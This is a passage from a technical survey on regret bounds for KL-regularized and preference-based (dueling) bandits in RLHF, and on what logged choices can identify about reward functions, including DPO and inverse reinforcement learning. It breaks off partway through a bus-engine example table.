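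Ji and colleagues solve this by drawing the unknown mean uniformly from an interval around $1/2$. At round $t$, they divide the interval into blocks of length $4\Delta_t$, where $\Delta_t$ is of order $\sqrt{K/t}$, adjusted slightly so that a whole number of blocks fits. Drawing the mean uniformly is then equivalent to drawing a point $x$ uniformly from the middle halves of the blocks and tossing a fair coin to choose between $x+\Delta_t$ and $x-\Delta_t$. Even a learner that knew $x$ would not have enough evidence by round $t$ to determine the coin's outcome reliably.

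This gives a lower bound on the average loss at every round under a single prior. The proof divides the interval into shorter blocks in later rounds. With $\Delta_t=1/\sqrt t$, their length is 0.4 at round 100 and 0.04 at round 10,000. The prior stays the same, so the average losses can be added across rounds, and at least one mean in the interval must give regret at least as high as the average. The interval's length is about $2.8/\eta$, so the blocks fit only from about round $\eta^2K$ onwards. The sum of $1/t$ therefore starts there, which is why the bound contains $\log(T/(\eta^2K))$.

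Getting the factor of $K$ requires more unknown arms. Under a strong penalty and a uniform reference policy, a good policy gives each arm a probability of only about $1/K$, so an error about one arm causes a loss of about $\eta\Delta^2/K$. Ji and colleagues make half the arms uncertain at once. The learner must divide its $t$ pulls among them, so each gets about $2t/K$ on average. With $\Delta_t$ of order $\sqrt{K/t}$, the learner remains unsure about a constant fraction of the arms, and its total loss per round is of order $\eta K/t$.

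The constant in the proof is about $1/60{,}000$, so the theorem establishes an order of growth but is of little use as a numerical bound. With four arms and $\eta=5$, its lower bound on regret over a million rounds is less than 0.01. When $\eta$ is below about 2.8, the rewards in the proof fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Using a narrower interval fixes this but changes the logarithm to $\log(T/K)$, up to constants.

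### Optimism and greedy sampling

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced the KL-UCB algorithm in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. For online learning with a KL penalty, they proved the first logarithmic upper bound that doesn't require a coverage assumption. In the version for $K$ arms, the learner adds to each arm's average reward a bonus inversely proportional to the square root of the arm's number of pulls. It then samples an arm from the best KL-regularized policy for these optimistic rewards.

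Optimism helps because it lets us bound the loss using estimation errors under the learner's own policy, which collects the data. For any estimate $\hat r$, the loss is at most $\eta$ times the average squared error of $\hat r$ under some policy between the learner's and the best one. That intermediate policy may often choose a response the learner has seldom tried and wrongly considers bad. But if $\hat r$ is never below the true reward, the same bound holds with the average taken under the learner's policy. The squared bonus for an arm with $N$ pulls is proportional to $1/N$, so each arm contributes about $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, and the sum over $K$ arms is of order $K\log T$.

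The second logarithm in Ji and colleagues' upper bound comes from the size of the bonus, which must be large enough to keep the estimates optimistic in all $T$ rounds with high probability. They suspect that this requirement causes most of the remaining gap, and that an analysis of expected regret could close it. The rough calculation for $K$ responses, which involves no bonus, also gives a single logarithm. Their proof must also account for arms being drawn at random, which makes the actual pulls differ from those the policy would make on average. A standard inequality bounds this effect by order $\sqrt T$, which is much larger than the logarithm. They get a smaller bound by tracking how the variance falls as pull counts grow.

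Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that applies to much more than separate arms. It is of order $\eta\,d\log(N_{\mathcal R}T)$, where $N_{\mathcal R}$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that has fitted the old data can still predict new data wrongly. For $K$ separate arms, this gives $\eta K^2\log^2T$, and Ji and colleagues reduce $K^2$ to $K$. Zhao and colleagues also prove a logarithmic bound for problems in which actions affect later states.

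Greedy sampling doesn't use the bonus. Wu and colleagues fit a model to the data so far and draw a response from the policy that would be best if the fitted model were correct. They prove logarithmic regret in $T$, even though their learner only observes which of two responses somebody prefers. Since all candidate policies stay within a bounded factor of the reference policy, the average error under one policy can't be much larger than under another. In their simulations, greedy sampling did about as well as more elaborate methods.

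The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty weakens, which corresponds to a larger $\eta$. According to Ji and colleagues, the bound for greedy sampling includes a factor of $e^{2\eta}$, which is 7.4 at $\eta=1$ but about 485 million at $\eta=10$. Suppose two responses have equal reference probability and one has an estimated reward 0.8 lower. A greedy policy still chooses that response 31% of the time at $\eta=1$, but only about once in 3,000 rounds at $\eta=10$. Wu and colleagues' algorithm also gets data from the reference policy, which supplies the second response of the pair in every round. Their regret counts only the greedy policy's loss, so these extra draws don't add to it.

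### Low regularized regret can hide large ordinary losses

Ji and colleagues tested the two regimes in a simulation with four arms, whose mean rewards were $\Delta$, $2\Delta$, 0 and 0. They ran KL-UCB for a million rounds with a uniform reference policy and $\eta$ set to 5, 20, 100, 500 or infinity, which means no penalty. For each $\eta$, they tried many values of $\Delta$ and used the highest regret to approximate the worst case.

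Without a penalty, regret grew like $\sqrt t$ after the first hundred rounds. With a penalty, growth slowed gradually, and more so for smaller $\eta$. This fits the theory, because with four arms the threshold $\sqrt{t/4}$ reaches 5 at round 100, 20 at round 1,600 and 100 at round 40,000. It reaches 500 only in the last round, so the run with $\eta = 500$ never gets beyond the threshold.

All these curves show KL-regularized regret. By the rough calculation, the writing assistant with $\eta=1$ has a regularized regret of only about 14 over a million rounds. But its ordinary regret is about 108,000, because the best policy for $\eta=1$ gets 0.108 less reward per round than the best ordinary policy. In another simulation by Ji and colleagues, with five arms, the learned policy stayed close to the reference policy when $\eta$ was 2 and approached the best ordinary policy only as $\eta$ increased.

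A larger $\eta$ reduces this loss but makes learning harder. For a uniform reference policy, the definition of $J$ gives

$$\text{ordinary regret}\;\le\;\frac{T\log K}{\eta}+\text{KL-regularized regret}.$$

The first term bounds how much the best regularized policy can lose by staying close to the reference policy. It falls as $\eta$ grows, while the strong-penalty bound on the second term grows roughly like $\eta K$. The two balance near $\eta=\sqrt{T/K}$, where both are of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithms. A learner that weakens the penalty enough to do well on ordinary regret therefore has the usual worst-case rate.

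### Penalties other than KL

Most proofs of these fast rates use the explicit formula for the best KL-regularized policy, so it was unclear whether other penalties would work. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show that the formula isn't essential. They study a model of pairwise preferences that allows cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They prove that a greedy policy's loss is at most proportional to the squared estimation error for any strongly convex penalty (one with curvature bounded away from zero).

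Their regret bound for greedy sampling is of order $\eta d^4(\log T)^2/C_{\min}$ up to further logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features describing a response. The quantity $C_{\min}$, which must be positive, measures how well the available responses cover all directions in feature space. The bound no longer depends exponentially on $\eta$, but the factor $d^4$ makes it large when responses have many features.

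*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves logarithmic regret for an optimistic algorithm with a broad family of penalties of the form $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))]$, where $f$ is convex and its derivative is invertible and undefined at zero. The usual KL penalty, the reversed KL penalty ($\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$), and a mixture of KL and chi-squared penalties all meet these conditions. The constant in the regret bound includes a factor that depends on $f$. This factor is 1 for the usual KL penalty, and for the reversed one it is the largest ratio of a candidate policy's probability to the reference probability. The theorem doesn't cover a pure chi-squared penalty, which can give some responses zero probability, or total variation, whose $f$ has no curvature on either side of its kink.

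## What changes when feedback is a choice between two options?

Suppose the writing assistant never receives a numerical reward. In each round it shows a reader two responses and records which one the reader prefers. Researchers call this the dueling bandit problem. It first arose in work on search engines, where people's behaviour can show which of two rankings they prefer without giving either a score.

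### The best pair provides no information

Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that arm $i$ beats arm $j$, so that $p_{ji}=1-p_{ij}$ and $p_{ii}=1/2$. Suppose arm 1 is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other arm more than half the time, and let $s_i=p_{1i}-1/2$ be the shortfall of arm $i$. Comparing arms $i$ and $j$ usually counts as a regret of $(s_i+s_j)/2$, because the reader has to look at both. If arm 1 beats arm 2 in 60% of comparisons, comparing the two adds 0.05 to the regret, and comparing arm 2 with itself adds 0.1.

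The only pair with zero regret is the winner against itself, and the result of that comparison is a fair coin flip whatever the other probabilities are. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that a learner who chooses this pair has in effect stopped gathering information. In practice, the learner serves the best response without asking anyone to choose.

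In an ordinary bandit, pulling the best arm gives information about its reward, which sometimes rules out every confusing alternative and keeps regret bounded. When feedback is a choice between two options, comparing the best arm with itself gives no information, so every possible world with a different winner is a confusing alternative. Regret is therefore at least logarithmic even if the learner knows that only two worlds are possible, as long as no single comparison can settle which one is true.

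This conclusion depends on counting the shortfall of both arms. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also describe "weak" regret, which counts only the better arm of the pair. Under that definition, the learner can compare the winner with any other arm without adding to its regret, so it can keep testing forever and the argument for logarithmic regret no longer applies.

### How often an inferior arm must face a better one

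In *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015) found the exact constant for problems with a Condorcet winner. The fundamental inequality gives a short derivation. For an inferior arm $i$, the confusing alternative raises arm $i$'s chance of winning to just above 1/2 against every arm that beats or ties with it and leaves all other pairs unchanged, which makes arm $i$ the Condorcet winner.

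Let $Z$ be the share of rounds in which the learner compares arm $i$ with itself. In the true world each such round adds $s_i$ to the regret, so for a uniformly good algorithm the expected share tends to 0. In the alternative every other pair adds regret, so the share tends to 1. The learner can behave this differently only if its data distinguish the two worlds, which requires

$$\sum_{j:\,p_{ij}<1/2}\mathbb{E}[N_{ij}(T)]\;\mathrm{kl}(p_{ij},\tfrac12)\;\gtrsim\;\log T,$$

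where $N_{ij}(T)$ counts the comparisons of $i$ with $j$. Comparisons of $i$ with itself add nothing to the left-hand side, because they are fair coin flips in both worlds.

A learner that uses a single rival $j$ must therefore compare $i$ with it about $\log T/\mathrm{kl}(p_{ij},1/2)$ times. These comparisons help to rule out only $i$, the arm that tends to lose them, so the learner has to pay for each inferior arm separately. Choosing the cheapest rival for each arm gives

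$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\log T}\;\ge\;\sum_{i\ne1}\ \min_{j:\,p_{ij}<1/2}\ \frac{s_i+s_j}{2\,\mathrm{kl}(p_{ij},1/2)}.$$

This is the Graves–Lai program with pairs as actions, and here it has an explicit solution. For an arm that beats the winner 40% of the time, the divergence $\mathrm{kl}(0.4,0.5)$ is 0.0201, so over a million rounds the learner needs to compare that arm with the winner about 686 times. Each comparison adds 0.05 to the regret, for a total of about 34.

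### The cheapest rival

Comparing a losing arm with the overall winner is not always the way to rule it out with the least regret. In an example from Komiyama and colleagues, arm 1 beats each of three other arms 60% of the time. Those three form a cycle in which arm 2 beats arm 3, arm 3 beats arm 4, and arm 4 beats arm 2, each 90% of the time.

| How to rule out arm 2 in a million rounds | Comparisons | Regret per comparison | Total regret |
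|---|---|---|---|
| Compare it with arm 1, the winner | 686 | 0.05 | 34 |
| Compare it with arm 4 | 38 | 0.10 | 3.8 |

Comparing arm 2 with arm 4 adds twice as much regret per round as comparing one of them with the winner, since both are inferior, but a lopsided result needs far fewer repetitions. Preference cycles can't occur under the Bradley–Terry model. The winner then beats each arm more often than any other rival does and adds no regret itself, so comparing an arm with the winner is always the way to rule it out with the least regret.

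Komiyama and colleagues also designed algorithms to attain the bound. For each arm, the algorithms add up the evidence that it loses to some other arm, and keep testing it until this total exceeds the lowest total among the arms by a little more than $\log t$. The simplest version uses the apparent winner as the rival. Another version first estimates which rival can rule out the arm with the least regret, and the researchers prove that this version attains the optimal constant. In real data on 16 search rankers, always using the winner as the rival raised the theoretical constant by less than 1.2% on average.

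The asymptotic bound omits the comparisons needed to find a strong rival. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, study a learner that must name the winner with error probability at most $\delta$. Suppose each inferior arm loses by a wide margin $\Delta$ to just one of the $K$ arms. Confirming the loss takes about $\log(1/\delta)/\Delta^2$ comparisons, but finding the rival takes about $K/\Delta^2$. With 1,000 arms and $\delta=0.01$, the search takes over 200 times as many comparisons as the confirmation. Saad and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method avoids this trade-off, although comparing every arm with the winner may take fewer comparisons than searching.

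People's choices may not produce a Condorcet winner. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) instead uses the Copeland winner, the arm that beats the most others, which always exists. An optimal algorithm for the Condorcet problem can fail here. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) explains that one clear loss rules an arm out as the Condorcet winner, but a Copeland winner may lose to some arms.

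### How much one choice reveals about rewards

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response wins with probability $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is its reward minus the other's. If the learner's estimate of $z$ is off by a small amount $\delta$, the KL divergence per comparison is about

$$\frac{\sigma'(z)\,\delta^2}{2},\qquad \sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

The slope of the logistic curve at the true reward difference is the Fisher information that one comparison gives about that difference. The variance of the estimated difference is approximately one divided by the product of this information and the number of comparisons.

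| Reward difference | Chance that the better response wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

At equal rewards the divergence is $\delta^2/8$, a quarter of what a numerical reward with unit-variance noise provides, so the writing assistant needs about four times as many observations. If it assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, the bound of Komiyama and colleagues requires about 2,780 comparisons of B with A in a million rounds and 456 of C with A, up from 691 and 111 pulls with numerical rewards. Each comparison with A loses only half the gap in average reward, so the regret in reward units doubles, from 193 to about 390.

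Large reward differences cause a more serious problem. Suppose two good responses have rewards 5 and 6 points above that of a poor one. They beat the poor response 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so the learner gets little information about which is better by comparing each of them with the poor response. Comparing the two good responses directly is more informative, because the better one wins 73% of the time. How much the learner finds out therefore depends heavily on which pair it chooses.

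### Exponential factors in the guarantees

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace a common weakness of the theory to this flat part of the curve. The usual proof bounds regret by the errors in the estimated rewards. But the data directly limit only the errors in the predicted choice probabilities, and

$$\text{reward error}\;\approx\;\frac{\text{probability error}}{\sigma'(z)}.$$

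A worst-case proof divides by the slope at the largest possible reward difference, $R_{\max}$, which multiplies the regret bound by roughly $e^{R_{\max}}$. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) gives a factor of more than 22,000 for rewards between −5 and 5.

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, proves an upper bound on regret of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$ for rewards that are linear in $d$ features, where $\kappa$ is the largest inverse slope. The corresponding lower bound is of order $d\sqrt T$, without $\kappa$, so the two results leave open whether every learner's regret must include this factor.

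Some methods reduce the regret bound by using the slope at the pairs the learner compares instead of the worst-case slope. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) reviews them. For the related logistic bandit, in which each action gives a yes-or-no reward, they reduce the bound to order $d\sqrt T+\kappa d^2$. The worst-case factor $\kappa$ no longer multiplies the main term, but the second term can still dominate. With $\kappa=22{,}000$ and $d=10$, the second term is larger until $T$ reaches about 48 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

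*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger exploration bonus to comparisons unlike those already in the data. In theory, the bonus still includes the inverse slope as a factor, which can be as large as $4e^S$ for reward differences up to $S$. The practical version replaces that factor with a scale estimated from past comparisons.

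Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, instead changes the opponent during training. It draws one response from the policy it is training and the other from an opponent, initially the reference policy, that stays fixed for a set number of rounds. The trained policy then becomes the next opponent. SE-POPO rewards exploration that might raise the win rate against the current opponent.

This works because a high win rate against a weak opponent is easy to learn, even though it gives little information about the best response. If the best response almost always beats the opponent, a policy with nearly the same win rate must earn at least a constant amount more reward than the opponent. About $R_{\max}$ such stages produce an opponent close enough to the best response for comparisons to be informative. After that, the loss in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times the loss in win rate.

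The number of comparisons needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best reward is then of order $dR_{\max}^7/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithms. The theorem assumes that choice probabilities are linear in known features and that the KL penalty is very weak. If the regret bound had a factor of $e^{R_{\max}}$ instead, the number of comparisons would have a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$. At $R_{\max}=5$, $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is about 22,000, which is less than the 78,000 for $R_{\max}^7$. At $R_{\max}=20$, $R_{\max}^7$ is 1.3 billion and $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is above $10^{17}$.

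SE-POPO's measured gains were modest. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for three rounds, using another model in place of human judges. On new prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for a method without an exploration bonus. In a separate test of the opponent's role, the trained model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both responses in each training pair came from the latest policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model.

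### When optimism compares the wrong responses

Optimism needs an adjustment before it can work with choices. Since choices don't fix the zero point of the rewards, an optimistic rule could raise every reward without fitting the choices any worse. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe how an algorithm called VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization) deals with this. It measures reward relative to a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, and chooses the reward function that maximizes

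$$\text{log-likelihood}(r)+\alpha\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}[r]-\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. VPO then draws both responses from the best policy for that reward function. With linear rewards its KL-regularized regret is of order $\sqrt T$, multiplied by $e^{(2+\eta)r_{\max}}$, where $r_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward parameters.

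Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that VPO really can take exponentially long to learn. In their example, response X has reward 1, while Y and Z have reward 0. The learner knows only that rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$. The reference policy is uniform, and the calibration policy plays X more than half the time. The failure then unfolds as follows:

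1. The first pair leaves out X with probability 4/9. The data then contain no information about X.
2. Since the calibration policy mostly plays X, the optimistic term is largest when X has reward 0 and Y or Z has reward $r_{\max}$. The rule therefore gives the best response the lowest possible reward.
3. The next policy chooses X with probability at most $1/(2+e^{\eta r_{\max}})$, so the next pair almost certainly leaves it out too.

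VPO keeps comparing Y with Z, although the uncertainty that matters is how each compares with X. If $\eta r_{\max}\ge3$, then for any $\alpha$, with probability at least 0.16, it loses at least 1/2 in every round from round 2 until about round $e^{\eta r_{\max}}/2$. With $\eta=10$ and $r_{\max}=1$, this lasts about 11,000 rounds, and the loss is about 0.93 per round. Li and Yan note that the best penalty for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, corresponded to $\eta$ between 50 and 100. Even at $\eta=50$, the failure would last more than $10^{21}$ rounds.

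The example depends on the calibration policy. If that policy mostly played Y and Z, the same optimism would favour a high reward for X, and the learner would soon try X.

A natural fix is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the calibration policy. Li and Yan interpret two other algorithms, XPO and SELM, as doing this with the reference policy as the calibration policy. But the flat part of the logistic curve then causes a different failure. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives a response with reward 0, and the alternatives have rewards $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}-2$. Both alternatives beat the usual response almost every time, so the learner can't tell which is better. If the reference policy gives each alternative with probability $1/m$, then with a fixed positive probability the learner loses at least 0.01 in every round from the second up to round $\min(m,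 e^{r_{\max}}/2)$. Under a weak penalty, the learner chooses the two alternatives about equally often and loses nearly 1 per round.

### Comparing each policy with the previous one

Li and Yan's own rule updates the calibration policy every round. It uses the current policy as the baseline when it computes the next one, then compares a response from each. The next policy favours responses that might be much better than the current ones, so the comparison tests the difference that made the learner choose them. In the first example, once the current policy has settled on Y and Z, the optimistic term favours a high reward for X, so the learner tries X. In the second example, the baseline soon stops producing the poor response, and the learner compares the two good ones directly.

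Their regret bound for a single prompt is of order

$$m^{1/\eta}\,T^{(1+\eta)/(1+2\eta)},$$

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of responses, $r_{\max}$ and $\log T$. Here $m$ limits how badly the reference policy disagrees with people: if people strongly prefer one response to another, the reference policy gives the preferred one at least $1/m$ times as often as the other. (What counts as a strong preference adds a separate term that doesn't grow with $T$, apart from logarithms.) With $\eta=10$ and $m=11{,}000$, the first factor is only about 2.5.

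The exponent of $T$ in Li and Yan's bound is close to 1/2 when the penalty is weak, rises to 2/3 at $\eta=1$, and approaches 1 as the penalty gets stronger. Greedy sampling's guarantee instead gets worse as the penalty weakens. For rewards between 0 and 1, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* removes the eluder-dimension factor from Wu and colleagues' bound for Bradley–Terry choices, leaving a bound that grows like $\eta e^{2\eta}\log^2T$. At $\eta=1$, this is much better than $T^{2/3}$ over long horizons, but Li and Yan's rule has the better guarantee when the penalty is weak.

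Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factor always requires a slower rate in $T$, but they have no matching lower bound. They also leave open whether their exponent is the best possible and whether the method extends to many prompts.

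## What can recorded choices reveal about a reward model?

A learner that works from a log can't collect new comparisons. A larger log reduces random error, but some facts about rewards can stay unknown at any log size. To find out which, suppose we know that people follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the log is large enough to give the exact win rate for every pair it compares. Identification then means finding the set of reward functions that would produce exactly these win rates, called the log's ambiguity class.

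### Chains of comparisons

Take a new prompt, again with three responses called A, B and C, and a log that compares only A with B. A wins 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this win rate corresponds to a reward difference of

$$r(A)-r(B)=\log\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx 1.$$

The two rewards could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100. C's reward could be −50 or +50, because it doesn't enter the likelihood.

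Comparing C with either A or B is enough to determine its reward relative to both. If B beats C 88% of the time, B's reward is 2 points above C's. Since A is 1 point above B, it is 3 points above C, and people should prefer A to C about 95% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. A direct comparison of A with C would test the choice model but wouldn't identify anything new.

The same reasoning works for any number of responses. If we draw a line between every two responses that the log compares, the reward difference between two responses connected by a chain of lines is the sum of the differences along the chain. Each connected group therefore has one free constant. The example had two groups and two free constants before anyone compared C with B, and one of each afterwards. People only compare responses to the same prompt, so responses to different prompts are never connected,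 and each prompt has at least one free constant. Zeng and colleagues note that knowing the reward of one reference response would remove such a constant.

If the logging policy draws the two responses in each pair independently, an unlimited log links all the responses the policy ever gives and leaves only the others unlinked. A log merged from several sources can have larger gaps. For example, if two companies each compared only their own models' responses to a prompt, the merged log would rank responses within each company but not across companies.

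Yet a fitted reward model scores every response, including those that the logged comparisons don't link. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026), each score is a weighted sum of known features, so a comparison depends only on how the two responses' features differ. The choices identify all the weights if the feature differences in the log vary in every direction. Otherwise, some change to the weights leaves the probability of every logged choice the same.

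Suppose the features are accuracy and length, and in every logged pair one extra point of accuracy comes with 100 extra words. The choices can't show whether people like accuracy or length. A model that uses only accuracy can fit them as well as one that uses only length, though the two would give a short, accurate response different scores. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic, cancels out of every comparison, so the choices can't identify its weight.

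A shared set of weights can also score C when no chain of comparisons reaches it, because comparisons among other responses can be used to estimate the weights on C's features. The accuracy of that score depends on the assumption that rewards are a weighted sum of these features. The features may come from a neural network, but Latham and Moharrami caution that fitting weights to them doesn't establish that the true rewards have this form.

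### Where the scale comes from

The reward difference of 1 between A and B is measured in units set by the spread of the Gumbel errors in people's perception of rewards. Doubling every reward and every error would leave every choice unchanged, so the choices alone can't determine the scale. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale by assuming that the errors always have the same spread.

People who make mistakes can reveal more about their rewards than people who don't. A person who never errs picks A over B every time, whether the difference in reward is 0.1 or 10, so their choices reveal only the order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people pick B shows the size of the difference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the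 noise and on knowing the choice probabilities exactly.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, drop the assumption of equal spread. They want to represent responses on which people disagree, whereas the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only as a small reward difference. In their model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, the perceived reward of response $y$ is Gaussian with mean $r(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$, so

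$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\sqrt{s(A)^2+s(B)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. A win rate of 73% now corresponds to a difference of 0.87 if both standard deviations are 1, and 8.7 if both are 10. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no choice probability. With few responses, the ambiguity is larger still. Three responses have three means and three standard deviations, which leaves four unknowns after we fix the zero and the scale, but there are only three win rates.

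Fang and colleagues resolve this with two anchor questions about each response on its own: does its quality reach a lower level $\tau_1$, and does it reach a higher level $\tau_2$? If a fraction $q_k$ of answers to question $k$ are yes, let $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. The model implies $r-\tau_k=s\,z_k$ for both levels, and solving the two equations gives

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

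Suppose the levels are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, its reward has a mean and standard deviation of about 1. With 60% and 40%, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 2. A single anchor question would fix the zero but not the scale, because we could stretch all rewards away from that level and multiply all standard deviations by the same factor without changing any answer or choice.

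In a simulation, the two-anchor model recovered both the means and the variances, while models trained on choices alone did not. The theorem assumes that the anchor answers and the choices come from the same perceived rewards. In tests on real preference data, Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from other reward models and language-model judges. The method outperformed the alternatives they tried, but it may have learned those models' scale rather than that of the people who made the choices.

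The scale of the rewards doesn't affect which single response is best, but it does affect the best KL-regularized policy. That policy depends on $\eta r$, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling $\eta$. A developer can therefore tune $\eta$ to correct for a scaling factor that is the same for every prompt, but not for one that varies between prompts. Suppose people nearly always agree about arithmetic answers and are divided about poems. A Bradley–Terry reward model assigns larger reward differences to the arithmetic answers, so the trained policy concentrates more on the highest-reward responses for arithmetic than for poems. This is appropriate if the poems are nearly equal in quality, but may not be if people's tastes vary widely, and the win rates may be consistent with both explanations.

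### The reward inside a directly trained policy

When Rafailov and colleagues train a policy directly on choices, a method they call direct preference optimization, their loss uses the reward that the policy implies:

$$\hat r(y)=\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The formula for the best KL-regularized policy implies that the true reward is this log-ratio plus $\frac1\eta\log Z$, a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. With unlimited data, the method therefore identifies the same reward differences among linked responses as a Bradley–Terry reward model. It sets the free constant by convention, choosing the version of the reward for which $Z=1$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every ambiguity class contains a reward of this form, so the restriction to this form doesn't limit which preferences the method can represent.

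Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −2, the reference policy is uniform, and $\eta=1$. The trained policy gives them probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Their log-ratios to the reference policy are 0.75, −0.25 and −2.25, which are the rewards shifted down by 0.25. With $\eta=10$, the policy would choose A 22,000 times as often as B instead of 2.7 times, but the log-ratios of A and B divided by 10 would still differ by 1. The choices identify these scaled differences, while the policy also depends on $\eta$ and the reference policy.

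For the log that compares only A with B, the loss depends on the ratio of their two probabilities and not on the probability of C. A policy with probabilities of 73%, 27% and almost 0% for A, B and C has the same loss as one with 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%, so a policy can nearly always give a response that nobody has judged without increasing the loss. The probability it gives C depends on where training started and how the network generalizes. A separate reward model can likewise give C any score without fitting the log any worse.

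### When the log records actions

Some logs record what people did rather than which of two options they preferred, such as the treatments doctors gave or the answers experts wrote for a language model's training data. If a person picks each option on a known menu with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the option's reward, the logarithm of that probability is the reward minus a constant shared by every option on the menu. One-step choices therefore reveal the same reward differences as comparisons do. Zeng and colleagues treat both demonstrations and comparisons as choice data, and note that using demonstrations this way requires knowing every option on the menu.

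Behaviour is harder to interpret when today's action affects tomorrow's options. Economists model such behaviour as dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call the task of recovering the reward inverse reinforcement learning. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard versions are the same model. One attributes the randomness in people's actions to Gumbel-distributed shocks, the other to a bonus for acting randomly. In both, a person in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

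$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $V$ is the value of being in a state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Action frequencies reveal differences in $Q$ between actions in the same state, but not how much of a difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from future value.

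Take any function $h$ of the state and define a new reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+h(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')\mid s,a].$$

Under this reward, the value of each state $s$ rises by $h(s)$. The higher future value cancels the last term, so $Q(s,a)$ rises by $h(s)$ for every action and the policy stays the same. This change to the reward is called shaping. As Kang recounts, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that dynamic discrete choice has essentially no other ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the corresponding result for the version with a randomness bonus. They also point out that $S$ states and $K$ actions give $SK$ rewards, but the policy supplies only $S(K-1)$ independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $S$ unknowns, one value of $h$ for each state.

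Setting $h=-V$ turns the reward into $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the observed policy. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that this is therefore a valid reward function. Under this reward, every state has a value of zero, so the person behaves as if the future didn't matter.

A classic application is John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. In a much simpler version, an owner decides each month whether to keep or replace an engine. An engine counts as new for one month after a replacement and as old after that. The discount factor is 0.9. The owner replaces old engines half the time and new ones 10% of the time. The table gives three reward functions that each fit this behaviour exactly.

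| | Log of the policy | Shaped with h(new) = 2, h(old) = 0 | Replacing pays the same for old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for keeping an old engine | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
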